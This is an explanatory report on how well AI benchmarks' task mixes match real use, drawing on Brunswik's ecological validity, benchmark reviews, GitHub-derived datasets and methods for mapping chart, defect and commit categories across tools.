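# Ecological validity of AI benchmarks: how closely their tasks match real use found in public code

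## What does it mean for a benchmark to match real use?

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's tasks and conditions resemble the setting that people want to draw conclusions about. The term comes from psychology, and researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the value of benchmarks to their role as proxies for real-world performance. How well a benchmark fills that role depends partly on how closely its tasks resemble what people do in practice. For programming, there are plentiful records of this, especially public source code, and researchers have begun to count what those records contain and compare the counts with benchmarks.

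### A score is an average over chosen tasks

Most benchmarks come down to one number, often the percentage of tasks solved. That number is an average, and its weights come from whoever assembled the tasks. Take an invented test of chart-drawing, in which a model gets some data and a plain-language request and has to write code that draws the chart (a job that researchers call text-to-vis). Suppose the test has 100 tasks, 80 of them bar charts and 20 of them scatter plots. Its task distribution, or task mix, is the share of each kind of task, here 80/20, and the score works out as

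score = 0.8 × (success rate on bar charts) + 0.2 × (success rate on scatter plots)

Model A gets 90% of bar charts and 50% of scatter plots right, while model B gets 75% of each. On a benchmark with 80 bar charts and 20 scatter plots, model A scores 82 and model B scores 75. With 30 bar charts and 70 scatter plots, model A scores 62 and model B still scores 75, so the ranking flips even though neither model has changed.

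Nothing makes 80/20 the right mix. The builder may have chosen it because bar charts were easy to collect. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* reports a hypothesis called the "benchmark lottery", which holds that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods rank. A method may therefore come first because of how the benchmark was built.

### Brunswik's two ideas

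The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a much narrower meaning than it has now. People and animals can't directly observe much of what they need to know, so they rely on cues. Brunswik used the term for how well a cue indicates the hidden fact, usually expressed as a correlation. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) give an example in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. Someone who has to say which of two American cities is larger might pick the one with a famously busy airport. Among the 50 largest US cities, that cue has an ecological validity of 0.6, which in this case means that it picks the right city 60% of the time. The figure describes the world, or a defined part of it, and doesn't depend on any experiment.

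Brunswik's other idea, representative design, was about experiments. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) accused psychologists of a double standard because they chose their sample of people carefully but took little care over their sample of situations. His worst examples came from research on whether people can judge intelligence from a face. One study showed films of 15 students to 323 judges. Another writer relied on a newspaper story about a crowd that failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal seated on the same stage. Even if the crowd was a decent sample of judges, two men are too few to represent faces in general.

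The remedy was to sample situations too. In a study of how well people perceive size, a recorder stopped a student at random moments of her day over four weeks and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Across the 93 situations Brunswik analysed, her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about 0.99. Brunswik conceded that the work had taken an "almost inordinate amount" of time. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) states the rule behind the method, which is that an experimenter may generalize only to the circumstances or objects that the experiment has sampled.

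Using representative questions greatly changed the results of research on overconfidence. Psychologists had repeatedly found that people are too sure of their general knowledge; only about 80% of the answers they call 100% certain are right. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that this was because test writers favoured tricky questions, such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more people, where judging by the airports gives the wrong answer. When people compared randomly drawn pairs of German cities, they got 71.7% right and put their confidence at 70.8%. On a selected set of questions, they were overconfident again, with 52.9% right and 66.7% confidence. Dhami and colleagues (one of whom, Hoffrage, had worked on that experiment) also cite a later review of 130 data sets, in which overconfidence was pronounced for selected questions and close to zero on average for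 representative ones.

The evidence is less consistent elsewhere. Dhami and colleagues looked for studies that compared people's judgments on realistic and artificial cases. The two most rigorous studies both found differences. Of seven less rigorous studies, four found differences and three did not. So an unrepresentative set of items can distort a result badly, but it doesn't always, and someone needs to check whether it has.

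### How the term changed its meaning

Around the early 1970s, by Hammond's estimate, psychologists began using "ecological validity" to describe the hope that laboratory results would hold outside the laboratory. Hammond, who had been Brunswik's student, called this a corruption of the term. He found it ironic because psychologists were now demanding roughly the representative design they had ignored when it went by its proper name. The confusion has carried over into AI. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) defines ecological validity as the extent to which a benchmark's tasks resemble real workflows and credits Brunswik's 1956 book, where the phrase refers to cues.

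AI researchers use the term in its modern sense, as this report does from here on. That sense has a weakness, which Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) describe in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. They complain that psychologists call experiments ecologically valid or invalid without giving a definition or criteria, and that "the real world" is too vague to generalize to. They advise always naming the particular context of interest. For a chart-drawing test, that context might be the figures in physics papers or a sales team's weekly slides, which are unlikely to have the same mix of charts. Brunswik had a similar problem, and admitted that the size study lacked a precise definition of the population of situations it had sampled.

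### Language systems and five departures from real use

*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) gives the fullest early statement of the problem for language systems. It covers software that people instruct in ordinary language, such as a voice assistant or a tool for querying a database. The paper first describes an ideal procedure. Researchers find people who would benefit from such software for some task and record them attempting it with a simulated system, in which a human "wizard" turns each request into commands that the machine can execute. The researchers then train a model on the recordings and have people from the same group try it and report how satisfied they are.

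Few benchmarks were made that way. The paper lists five common departures, and the most obvious is synthetic language, where a program generates the requests from a grammar and the results are either very simple or barely readable. Other benchmarks use artificial tasks, such as a game in which the player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. Scripts and priming are a less obvious problem. In MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants, participants worked from written prompts and echoed their wording. One asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would say "Chinese restaurant". Some benchmarks take real questions from search-engine logs but allow only a single turn, even though 36% of the questions in one small collection of conversations with a database depended on earlier parts of the conversation.

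The remaining departure, collecting data from people who are not the prospective users, has the best evidence because one such benchmark can be compared with data from real users. VQA, a benchmark of more than 750,000 questions about images, was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but its questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, gathered photographs and questions from blind people themselves. Their questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many had no answer because the photograph was too poor. Models of the time struggled with them. For several other benchmarks, de Vries and colleagues argue from examples instead of such a comparison. One is Spider, a set of questions about databases written by 11 computer science students. The students wrote the questions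 to cover patterns in the query language SQL, not because they wanted the answers, and some questions read like literal translations of the query.

De Vries and colleagues think artificial tasks are useful for trying out new ideas. They object mainly to incremental gains on such tasks, because those gains may never reach a real application. They also suggest an easier first step than the full ideal: making the test data realistic and leaving the much larger training data as it is.

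### Four kinds of validity, and one lopsided test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of validity for benchmarks of language models. The broadest is construct validity, which is whether a score is good evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. In the earlier chart-drawing test with its 80 bar charts, if every request contains the words "bar chart" and the exact names of the data columns, a model might score well by copying, and the score would reveal little about skill with charts. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* mentions a more extreme failure, in which models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays.

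Content validity is how well a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. The chart test has poor content validity because it has no line charts, histograms or maps. Its builder could fix that by including ten of every known chart type, but the new test might still have poor ecological validity, because hardly anyone draws all chart types equally often. Conversely, the original test, despite its gaps, has exactly the right mix for an office where four in five charts are bar charts and the rest are scatter plots.

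Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that people care about, such as how many of a model's charts an analyst can use without redrawing them. A test full of bar charts could have high predictive validity if models that are good at bar charts also tend to be good at other charts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* gives a reasonable defence of this kind for ImageNet, an image-sorting benchmark. Its particular categories matter little in themselves, but researchers took success on it as evidence of a general ability with images. Whether a score supports such a conclusion has to be tested for each benchmark, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check scores against the deployment outcomes they are taken to represent. Studies of usefulness try to make that check. Resemblance to real use gives a reason to expect that a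 score will carry over, but it doesn't replace the check.

### What 29 reviewers made of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also conducted the widest survey of how realistic benchmarks are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, filtered them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and ended with 445 that each introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts filled in a questionnaire on each paper. One question was whether the task was ecologically valid, explained as "would a person really use a model in this way?" A benchmark could receive more than one answer, so the shares below overlap.

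| Kind of task | Example from the review | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | Writing a correct database query from a plain-language question | Under 10% |
| Partly real task | Shopping requests from real people, carried out on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe | 40.7% |

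Of the benchmarks, 28.5% used only constructed tasks, 12.3% used only readily available data, and 7.0% chose tasks only by random sampling, the method Brunswik preferred.

On the questionnaire, the reviewers also recorded whether each benchmark's makers had compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. They answered no for 308 benchmarks and yes for 23, and judged another 119 to be realistic already. The review's headline figure, that 31.2% of papers include such a comparison, seems to combine the last two groups. Only about 5% of the benchmarks had an actual comparison.

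The shares in the table are rough, because specialists who read the same paper usually disagreed about how realistic its task was. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and they chose the same answer on task realism 31.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any item and less than half the average of 68.1%. Bean and colleagues take this as a sign that the definitions need work. The disagreement is also a good reason to measure something more definite than an overall impression.

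### The mix, the request and the marking

A benchmark can be unrealistic in at least three ways. Its mix of tasks can be wrong, as in a test with 80% bar charts for people who mostly draw line charts. Its requests can have implausible content, or they can take a form that nobody uses. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates realism of content from realism of style because an example can have either without the other. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates unrealistic form with a patient who tells the doctor about a sore elbow and adds "choose option C".

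A benchmark's scoring can also differ from how people judge answers in real use. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and 13.0% used human ratings. A manager who asked for a chart of sales by region would accept any of several charts, but an exact match allows only one. For conversations, de Vries and colleagues point out that the usual method scores each reply as if all the earlier replies had been correct, so it can't show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes.

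A benchmark can do well in one of these respects and poorly in another. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* praises SWE-bench, a coding benchmark made from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, because fixing bugs is a natural, daily task. That is true, but even if every task in the benchmark is genuine, inspecting them one at a time won't show how much of a programmer's work consists of fixing bugs.

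This section focuses on the task mix and covers the form of requests and the marking of answers only where they affect the comparison. The task mix has the advantage that researchers can count it. They sort a benchmark's tasks into kinds and calculate each kind's share. To do the same for real use, they need field data, meaning records of what people did outside the test. For programming, they usually look in public code.

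## What does public code reveal about real use, and what does it leave out?

Researchers who compare coding benchmarks with real use have relied heavily on four sources of field data, three of which come from GitHub. GitHub keeps each project's files and their history in a repository, which is either public (readable by anyone) or private (readable only by people the owner admits).

*The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of source-code files copied from GitHub to train AI models that write code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a collection of pull requests by coding agents, AI systems that can carry out a programming task largely on their own. A pull request is a proposal to change a project. It contains the altered code, a title and a description, and the project's maintainers review it and either merge it or turn it down. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) is the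 latest edition of the company's annual report on activity across the site. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows a programmer two AI suggestions for what to type next. The programmer accepts one or ignores both.

| Source | One record | How many | Who produced them | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (first version) | A source file | 317 million, in 30 languages | Owners of public repositories with permissive licences | Copied November 2021 to June 2022 |
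| AIDev | A pull request by one of five agents | 932,791, from 116,211 repositories | Agents working with 72,189 developers | Up to 1 August 2025 |
| Octoverse 2026 | An event on the site, published only as part of a total | 1.3 billion merged pull requests, among other totals | GitHub's users and their agents | October 2025 to September 2026 |
| Copilot Arena | A choice between two suggestions | 11,604, out of 4.5 million suggestions | 1,642 users of the extension | Three months |

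The Octoverse totals generally cover both public and private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They count activity and do not measure the quality of the resulting software.

### What is in the records

AIDev has only basic facts, such as the title, description, dates and agent, for most of its pull requests. For 33,596 of them (3.6%), it also has reviews, comments and line-by-line changes. These pull requests all come from repositories with more than 100 stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. An AI model labelled each of these pull requests by purpose, such as bug fix, new feature or documentation.

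The mix of tasks depends on which agents are in the sample, and a different set of agents would change it even if every developer kept doing the same work. OpenAI's Codex made 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Anthropic's Claude Code made 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) imply that bug fixes made up about 20% of Codex's pull requests but 40% of those by GitHub's own agent, Copilot. One likely reason is that people start the Copilot agent by assigning it an issue, a problem report or request on a project's page.

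The type of file also matters. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Do Text-to-Vis Benchmarks Test Real Use of Visualisations?*, searched The Stack for code that draws charts, both in ordinary Python files and in notebooks, which combine short blocks of code with text and results. An analyst can run one block, see the chart below it and adjust the code. About 36% of the notebooks used Matplotlib, a popular Python library for charts, compared with 3.5% of the Python files. Notebooks supplied 385,338 of the 849,801 Matplotlib samples, so leaving them out would have removed nearly half the study's evidence on how people draw charts in Python.

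Copilot Arena's records are the closest of the four to work in progress. The extension logs each choice, the file type, the length of the code before and after the cursor, and how long the suggestions took to appear. It collects the code itself only if the user's privacy settings allow it. Chi and colleagues advertised it in online open-source communities and gave users free access to the models but did not pay them. They say it is unclear how far their results cover all real-world uses. The choices also capture little of what happened, since users accepted only about one suggestion in every 390.

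### The case for public code

The most obvious advantage of public code is its quantity. Brunswik's study of size perception sampled the surroundings of a single student, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of chart programs from many people, at no cost beyond the computing.

The programmers also had their own reasons for writing those programs. They weren't given a script, so they couldn't echo a researcher's wording the way the participants in MultiWOZ did. For example, a programmer who set the title of an x-axis presumably wanted a title there.

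Other researchers can check the work, too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reuses AIDev and gives the dataset's exact revision and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, so another team can confirm that it has the same data. Copilot Arena is harder to check because Chi and colleagues released only a hand-picked set of examples to protect users' privacy. Outsiders cannot verify the totals GitHub reports in Octoverse.

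### Copies, licences and toy projects

Most files on GitHub are copies of other files. The 137 million repositories that Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded contained 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were unique. People copy whole libraries into their projects, and they make forks, which are copies of someone else's repository. A study that doesn't remove duplicates could count a chart from a much-copied tutorial thousands of times.

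Many people copy a file and change a line, so removing exact copies isn't enough. Kocetkov and colleagues treated two files as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was above 0.85. This measure is the number of elements the two files share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. Of the permissively licensed files, 38.6% were near-duplicates of others. The cleaning removed 52% of HTML files and 36% of Python files.

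Whether to remove copies depends on what a comparison is meant to count. If 1,000 students each run the same scatter plot code from a tutorial, they produce 1,000 charts from one distinct program. Removing copies gives a more accurate picture of the variety of programs but a less accurate one of how often people do each task.

Licences also limit which code a dataset includes. The first version of The Stack kept only files with permissive licences, which place few limits on reuse, and this removed about 90% of the collection by volume. Kocetkov and colleagues warn that the filter removed an especially large share of some languages, including SQL and TypeScript. For TypeScript, that is true only by volume. About 3% of its volume remained, but 26% of its files did, which is above the 19% average for all languages. SQL lost an especially large share by both measures. A gap analysis could therefore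 find different languages underrepresented in The Stack depending on whether it counts files or bytes.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a later version of The Stack that adds files with no licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) reports that this version contains over 3 billion files in more than 600 languages. The dataset still excludes copyleft code, whose licences generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. It also includes only each repository's main branch, so it omits experiments that programmers kept on side branches.

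Coursework and abandoned projects are harder to filter out because nothing in a file reliably marks it as either, so researchers filter by popularity or activity instead. *Developers and Generative AI* (Tufano, Pepe and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI use in open-source projects, dropped repositories with fewer than 10 stars to exclude toy projects. *GitHub Language Trends*, a small project that ranks programming languages by activity, drops repositories with fewer than 10 events in a month. It also drops bots and accounts with more than 1,000 events a month, which are usually automated.

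These cut-offs are crude. They can exclude an analyst's script for a monthly report, which may have no stars but is the kind of work a chart benchmark should cover, and keep a library with thousands of stars and hardly any charts. Coursework can also reflect real use, since students are many of the users of some AI tools.

### Work that never becomes public

Private code is probably the largest omission. Rudra (2025), in *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, reports that 81.5% of contributions on GitHub went to private repositories, even though 63% of repositories were public. If private work has the same task mix as public work, this does no harm, but public data can't show whether it does. In an invented case, documentation makes up 20% of changes in public repositories and 5% in private ones. With 81.5% of changes private, the overall share is

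0.185 × 20% + 0.815 × 5% ≈ 8%

which is less than half of what the public repositories would suggest. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* accordingly limits its findings to agents' pull requests in fairly popular open-source projects and makes no claim about private, legacy or human-written code.

Labeling mistakes can keep public code out of a study. Nguyen and colleagues tried to include MATLAB, a language for numerical computing, but found that The Stack had mislabeled its MATLAB files because of a file extension error. They wrote to the people responsible and got no reply, so their study covers four charting tools but not MATLAB.

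Public code leaves out people who make charts without writing code. Nguyen and colleagues name users of Tableau, an application for building charts on screen, as a group their results may not represent. A sales team that makes the charts for its weekly slides in a spreadsheet is also missing. This gap is especially serious for chart-making benchmarks, because people who can't write plotting code have the most to gain from a system that turns a plain-language request into a chart.

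### Code without the request

Even a complete archive of the world's code would contain only what people produced. If a file draws a bar chart sorted by height, its author may have asked an AI model for exactly that or may have tried pie charts first, and the file would look the same. Finished code also doesn't record planning or questions such as "why is my chart blank?" Default settings are similarly ambiguous, since a programmer who leaves the bars blue may like blue or may not know how to change the color.

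Pull requests preserve somewhat more, including descriptions and reviews. AIDev also includes proposals that maintainers rejected, so some failures are visible. But its smaller set of 33,596 pull requests has only 4,923 links to issues, so at most 15% of those pull requests link to an issue describing the problem. AIDev has no separate field for the instructions that developers typed to their agents.

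Some developers say publicly that they used AI, and Tufano and colleagues looked for these remarks on GitHub. In January 2025 they searched issues, pull requests and commit messages for "ChatGPT" and "Copilot". They got 1.18 million results, most of them false leads from projects that build a chatbot into their own software. They narrowed these to 35,572 by looking for phrases such as "ChatGPT to generate" and dropping projects with few stars. They then checked samples by hand and confirmed 343 uses of ChatGPT and 281 of Copilot, in 492 projects.

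The confirmed cases cover 64 kinds of task. Counting files would miss some of these, such as using ChatGPT to learn something. Only 84 of the 343 ChatGPT cases involved building or improving a feature. Tufano and colleagues call this view biased because it includes only cases that developers were willing to disclose.

Automatic text can distort such counts even more. Of the 32,651 likely traces of Copilot, 21,933 were pull requests with a description written by Copilot and a standard line saying so. This two-thirds share probably overstates how much of Copilot's use is summarizing pull requests, because Copilot labels its summaries but not most of the code it suggests. Tufano and colleagues classified these cases automatically and left them out of the sample they read.

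### AI-written code and old snapshots

People used to write nearly all public code, but much of it now comes from AI. According to EconoTimes, agents opened 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. GitHub regards the figure as a minimum because it includes only agents that the company can detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so agents are altering what a typical change looks like as well as the number of changes.

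Separating human code from AI code is getting harder. AIDev's makers identify agents by account names, labels and data attached to each change. Their earlier paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), compares agents' pull requests with 6,628 "human" ones from the same popular repositories. "Human" there means only that no agent created the pull request, so a programmer who accepted AI suggestions line by line would still count as human. Tufano and colleagues expect this mixing to be a growing problem for anyone who studies public code.

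How much AI-written code distorts evidence of real use depends on what researchers count. The purposes of agents' pull requests are decent evidence of what people delegate, because if an agent fixes a bug, somebody probably wanted it fixed. Details of style are less reliable. If a popular model added grid lines to every chart by default, public code would fill up with grid lines that nobody had asked for, and a benchmark full of them would start to look realistic.

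An older snapshot avoids most of this but reflects older coding practice. Kocetkov and colleagues finished copying The Stack in June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the second version draws on an archive from September 2023. By 2025, GitHub reported that TypeScript had overtaken Python as the language with the most contributors. Newer collections become outdated even faster. At the September 2026 rate, agents open as many pull requests in about six hours as AIDev contains, though GitHub's count generally includes private repositories and AIDev's doesn't.

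### When the benchmark and the yardstick share a source

A benchmark sampled from GitHub will resemble GitHub, but it may not resemble the work of the people who will use the AI system. If half of all charts on GitHub are line charts, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen GitHub charts will contain about 500 line charts. This almost perfect match with GitHub confirms that the sampling worked, but the match would be just as close if the intended users worked in an office where four in five charts are bar charts.

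This problem, known as circularity, affects real comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues found that the chart benchmark PlotCoder closely matched public code, and they attribute the similar chart types to both coming from GitHub. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) found large differences between the code-editing benchmark EDIT-Bench and Copilot Arena, even though EDIT-Bench's 108 problems came from users of Copilot Arena's extension. Because a shared source tends to make two task mixes look alike, it can create a false match but is unlikely to explain these differences. They more likely arose when EDIT-Bench's makers chose which problems to keep, or because the people who typed editing instructions were doing different work from those who accepted suggestions.

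Public code also contains benchmark problems. Kocetkov and colleagues found problem texts from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, in 336 of The Stack's permissively licensed Python files. With 23.6 million files in total, 336 are too few to change the overall mix of tasks, though they would matter more for a rare kind of task with only a few hundred examples. A more independent check on a benchmark drawn from GitHub needs data from elsewhere, such as logs of what people typed to an AI system.

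## How are different tools' names for the same thing matched?

To compare a benchmark's task mix with real use, researchers first need a common vocabulary, meaning one set of categories into which they can translate every tool's names. For example, Python's Matplotlib library has separate functions for vertical bars (`bar()`) and horizontal bars (`barh()`), while R's Graphics library uses `barplot()` for both. Treating each function name as a different kind of chart would produce three kinds and wrongly suggest that R programmers never draw two of them.

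### Building a table for four charting libraries

Nguyen and colleagues matched the names directly to each other. Besides Matplotlib and Graphics, they covered ChartJS, a JavaScript library, and Vega-Lite, in which users describe charts in JSON, a text format for structured data.

The researchers identified Matplotlib code in The Stack by looking for lines such as `import matplotlib.pyplot as plt`, which loads the library. For R, they used a list of function names from the Graphics package. A ChartJS chart always has parts called "type", "data" and "options", so they kept the JSON blocks that contained all three. They identified Vega-Lite by a line that every Vega-Lite description must include.

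Nguyen and colleagues then ran the Python and R files through a parser, a program that turns code into a syntax tree, which separates function names from their inputs. A plain text search for "plot" would also have found comments, file names and functions from other libraries. Matplotlib users often store a chart in a variable, commonly called `ax`, and call functions on it, so they also tracked variables to tell which calls belonged to Matplotlib.

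They then rewrote every call in one format. For example, this line draws a green line with a round marker at each point:

`ax.plot(x, color='green', marker='o')`

In the common format, it becomes:

`{"func_name": "plot", "args": ["x"], "kargs": {"color": "green", "marker": "o"}}`

The function is `plot`, and `x` is the data to draw. `color` and `marker` are parameters, settings that a programmer gives by name. The same format can hold benchmark tasks. ChartDialogs, one of the three chart benchmarks in the study, stores each request as a list of settings to change. A request to give a pie chart a smaller radius and larger text became a call to a function named `pie`, with `radius` set to "small" and `font_size` to "large".

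Nguyen and colleagues matched the names by hand. They took the 100 most frequent parameters in the public code and grouped those that control the same thing. Each group is an attribute, a property of a chart that code can set, such as the x-axis title or the thickness of bars. They then searched the top 500 parameters for more members of each group. If a library still had no match for an attribute, they searched the rest of its parameters, and if that failed, they wrote "not found".

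They checked the matches by reading each library's documentation, asking ChatGPT for explanations and further candidates, and running example code. Parameters with similar names can do different things. In Matplotlib, `width` sets the thickness of an upright bar in `bar()` but the length of a horizontal bar in `barh()`, where `height` sets the thickness. The finished table correctly puts the `width` of `bar()` and the `height` of `barh()` in the same row.

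The table has 62 attributes in 8 categories, such as axes, legend and grid, and covers about 850 parameters. This is its row for the x-axis title:

| Source | How to set the x-axis title |
|---|---|
| Matplotlib | `xlabel` in the function `xlabel()` or `set_xlabel()` |
| Graphics | `xlab` in the function `plot()` or `hist()` |
| ChartJS | `text` under `options.scales.x.title` |
| Vega-Lite | `title` under `encoding.x` or `encoding.x.axis` |
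| ChartDialogs | Not found |

With this row, `plot(xlab="Year")` in R and `set_xlabel("Year")` in Python each count as one x-axis title. The table allowed comparison of attributes across all the data, and two of the three benchmarks matched public code poorly. But somebody has to repeat this work for every new library.

### Translating into an existing standard

Researchers can avoid some of that work if their field already has a standard list. Security scanners, programs that search code for known kinds of mistakes, each have their own names for their rules. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog maintained by the MITRE Corporation, gives each kind of weakness a number. CWE-798, for instance, is the use of hard-coded credentials, such as a password written directly into a program. If two scanners' rules both point to CWE-798, their findings can be added together even if the rules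 have different names.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, used this approach to compare 787,562 human-written functions with AI-written versions of them. They scanned the code for security flaws with Semgrep and used, without changes, the CWE number that Semgrep's makers assign to each security rule.

The researchers had no ready-made labels for ordinary defects. They used a different checking tool for each of three languages and assigned the tools' 834 rules by hand to six types from Orthogonal Defect Classification, a standard that sorts defects by the kind of change needed to fix them. A Python rule called `used-before-assignment` went under "assignment" because the fix is to give a variable a value earlier. A Java rule against too many branches went under "algorithm" because the fix is to restructure the computation. One author made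 the first assignments, two others reviewed them independently, and the group discussed disagreements until reaching consensus.

An outside standard wasn't designed to favor a particular result, but the tools matched to it can still differ in thoroughness. The category for timing defects, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once, contains 19 rules for C, 11 for Java and only one for Python. Python code could therefore appear almost free of timing defects because the Python checker barely tests for them. Improta and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by using the same tool on human and AI code in the same language.

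Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, compared programming languages using the scanner CodeQL, which could detect 123 CWE types in Python and 170 in JavaScript. CodeQL found weaknesses in 16% of the Python files that programmers had credited to ChatGPT but only 9% of the JavaScript files, so Python's shorter list of detectable types is unlikely to explain the difference. Schreiber and Tippe also dropped every alert without a CWE number. That suits a study of security, but it would be a poor way to measure code quality in general, since 63% of CodeQL's 16,308 alerts were recommendations about things like unused variables.

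### Sorting with a language model

A request in ordinary language, such as "why does this crash?", has no function name or official number to look up, so researchers usually write a list of categories and have a language model assign each request to one. In programming, the categories are often intents, which are the kinds of work a request or change is for.

The most common list of change types comes from Conventional Commits, a format for the messages that programmers attach to their commits, or saved changes. Each message begins with a type, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a bug fix or "docs" for documentation. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* uses GPT-4.1-mini to assign each pull request in AIDev one of 11 types, based on its title and description. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the tasks of two code-editing benchmarks into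 the same 11 types.

The two projects' labels may not be comparable even though they come from the same list. The projects used different models and gave them different kinds of text. Pull request descriptions generally cover changes already made, while benchmark instructions are requests for changes, often only a few words long. The difference in models or in text could shift each label's share even if the underlying work were identical.

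Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, reduced this risk by using one model and one prompt for both kinds of data. The three work at JetBrains, which makes programming software, and they adapted their list of 16 intents from one the company already used. The list includes planning, code review, running commands and explaining a project's code. They classified about 14,000 messages that developers had sent to coding agents and found that these covered much more than the features and bug fixes that dominate benchmarks.

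They also checked how much the labels depended on the choice of model by having three models classify the same 100 sessions. Pairs of models agreed on 79.2%, 73.7% and 75.5% of labels, an average of 76.1%. All three models must therefore have agreed on between 64% and 74% of labels.

How often the models agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If each message has one correct label, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so the three models' average error rate must be at least 12%. It could be much higher, since models can make the same mistake, and Slinko and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human labels to test against.

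Another option is to use the types that programmers have already written. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects use coding agents, did this for a sample of 790 commits made with Claude Code. In 513 of them, the message followed the Conventional Commits format, so a simple program could read the type. Two of the researchers labeled the other 277 by hand. Using the written types avoids a model's mistakes, but it depends on programmers and their agents applying them consistently.

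### Labels designed for another purpose

Different tools' names for the same thing often don't match. Conventional Commits, a format for commit messages, is meant to keep a project's history readable and let software handle tasks such as choosing the next version number. It formally defines only two commit types, "feat" and "fix", but projects can invent others. *ComBeautify* (Raj, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 215,000 different types in over 20 million commits.

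They also looked at how programmers label one routine job, updating the outside libraries that a project depends on. Searching for phrases such as "bump deps", they counted the commits under five popular types:

| Type | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| chore | 46,850 | 67% |
| fix | 17,462 | 25% |
| build | 5,072 | 7% |
| feat | 731 | 1% |
| refactor | 131 | 0.2% |

A language model given written definitions should label commits more consistently than thousands of separate projects do, but the definitions have to be clear. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's prompt lists "dependency bumps" under "chore" and "external-dependency changes" under "build", so a dependency update fits both. *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts dependencies under "build" only. Merging the two types would remove this ambiguity but lose some detail.

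Other overlaps are harder to remove. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) notes that some types describe the purpose of a change and others describe the part of the project it affects. Repairing a broken automated test could therefore be labelled "fix" for its purpose or "test" for its location. A change can also serve several purposes but gets only one label.

Researchers handle such cases with tie-breaking rules, which affect the results. Slinko and colleagues count a message that contains only an error report as a bug fix. The developer may only have wanted to know what went wrong, which would belong under "debug", a separate intent for investigating a failure without fixing it. The opposite rule would lower the measured share of bug fixes.

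The choice of categories can matter even more. EDIT-Bench sorts its problems into feature additions, modifications, bug fixes and optimizations, and 22% are bug fixes. When Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur sorted the same problems into Conventional Commit types, 36% were labeled "fix". Conventional Commits has no type for modifications, so many of those problems probably ended up under "fix".

### Matches that are too broad, too narrow or missing

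One difficulty with a mapping table for code is deciding how finely to divide attributes. Nguyen and colleagues' row for color contains more than 20 Matplotlib parameters, including text and arrow colors, while their row for the number of histogram bins contains only one. Color would rank lower among the attributes if the table split it into line color, text color and so on. *VisCoder2* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chart benchmark with much coarser categories, such as bars, maps and music. These can accommodate eight languages, but they can't show whether anyone asked for an axis title.

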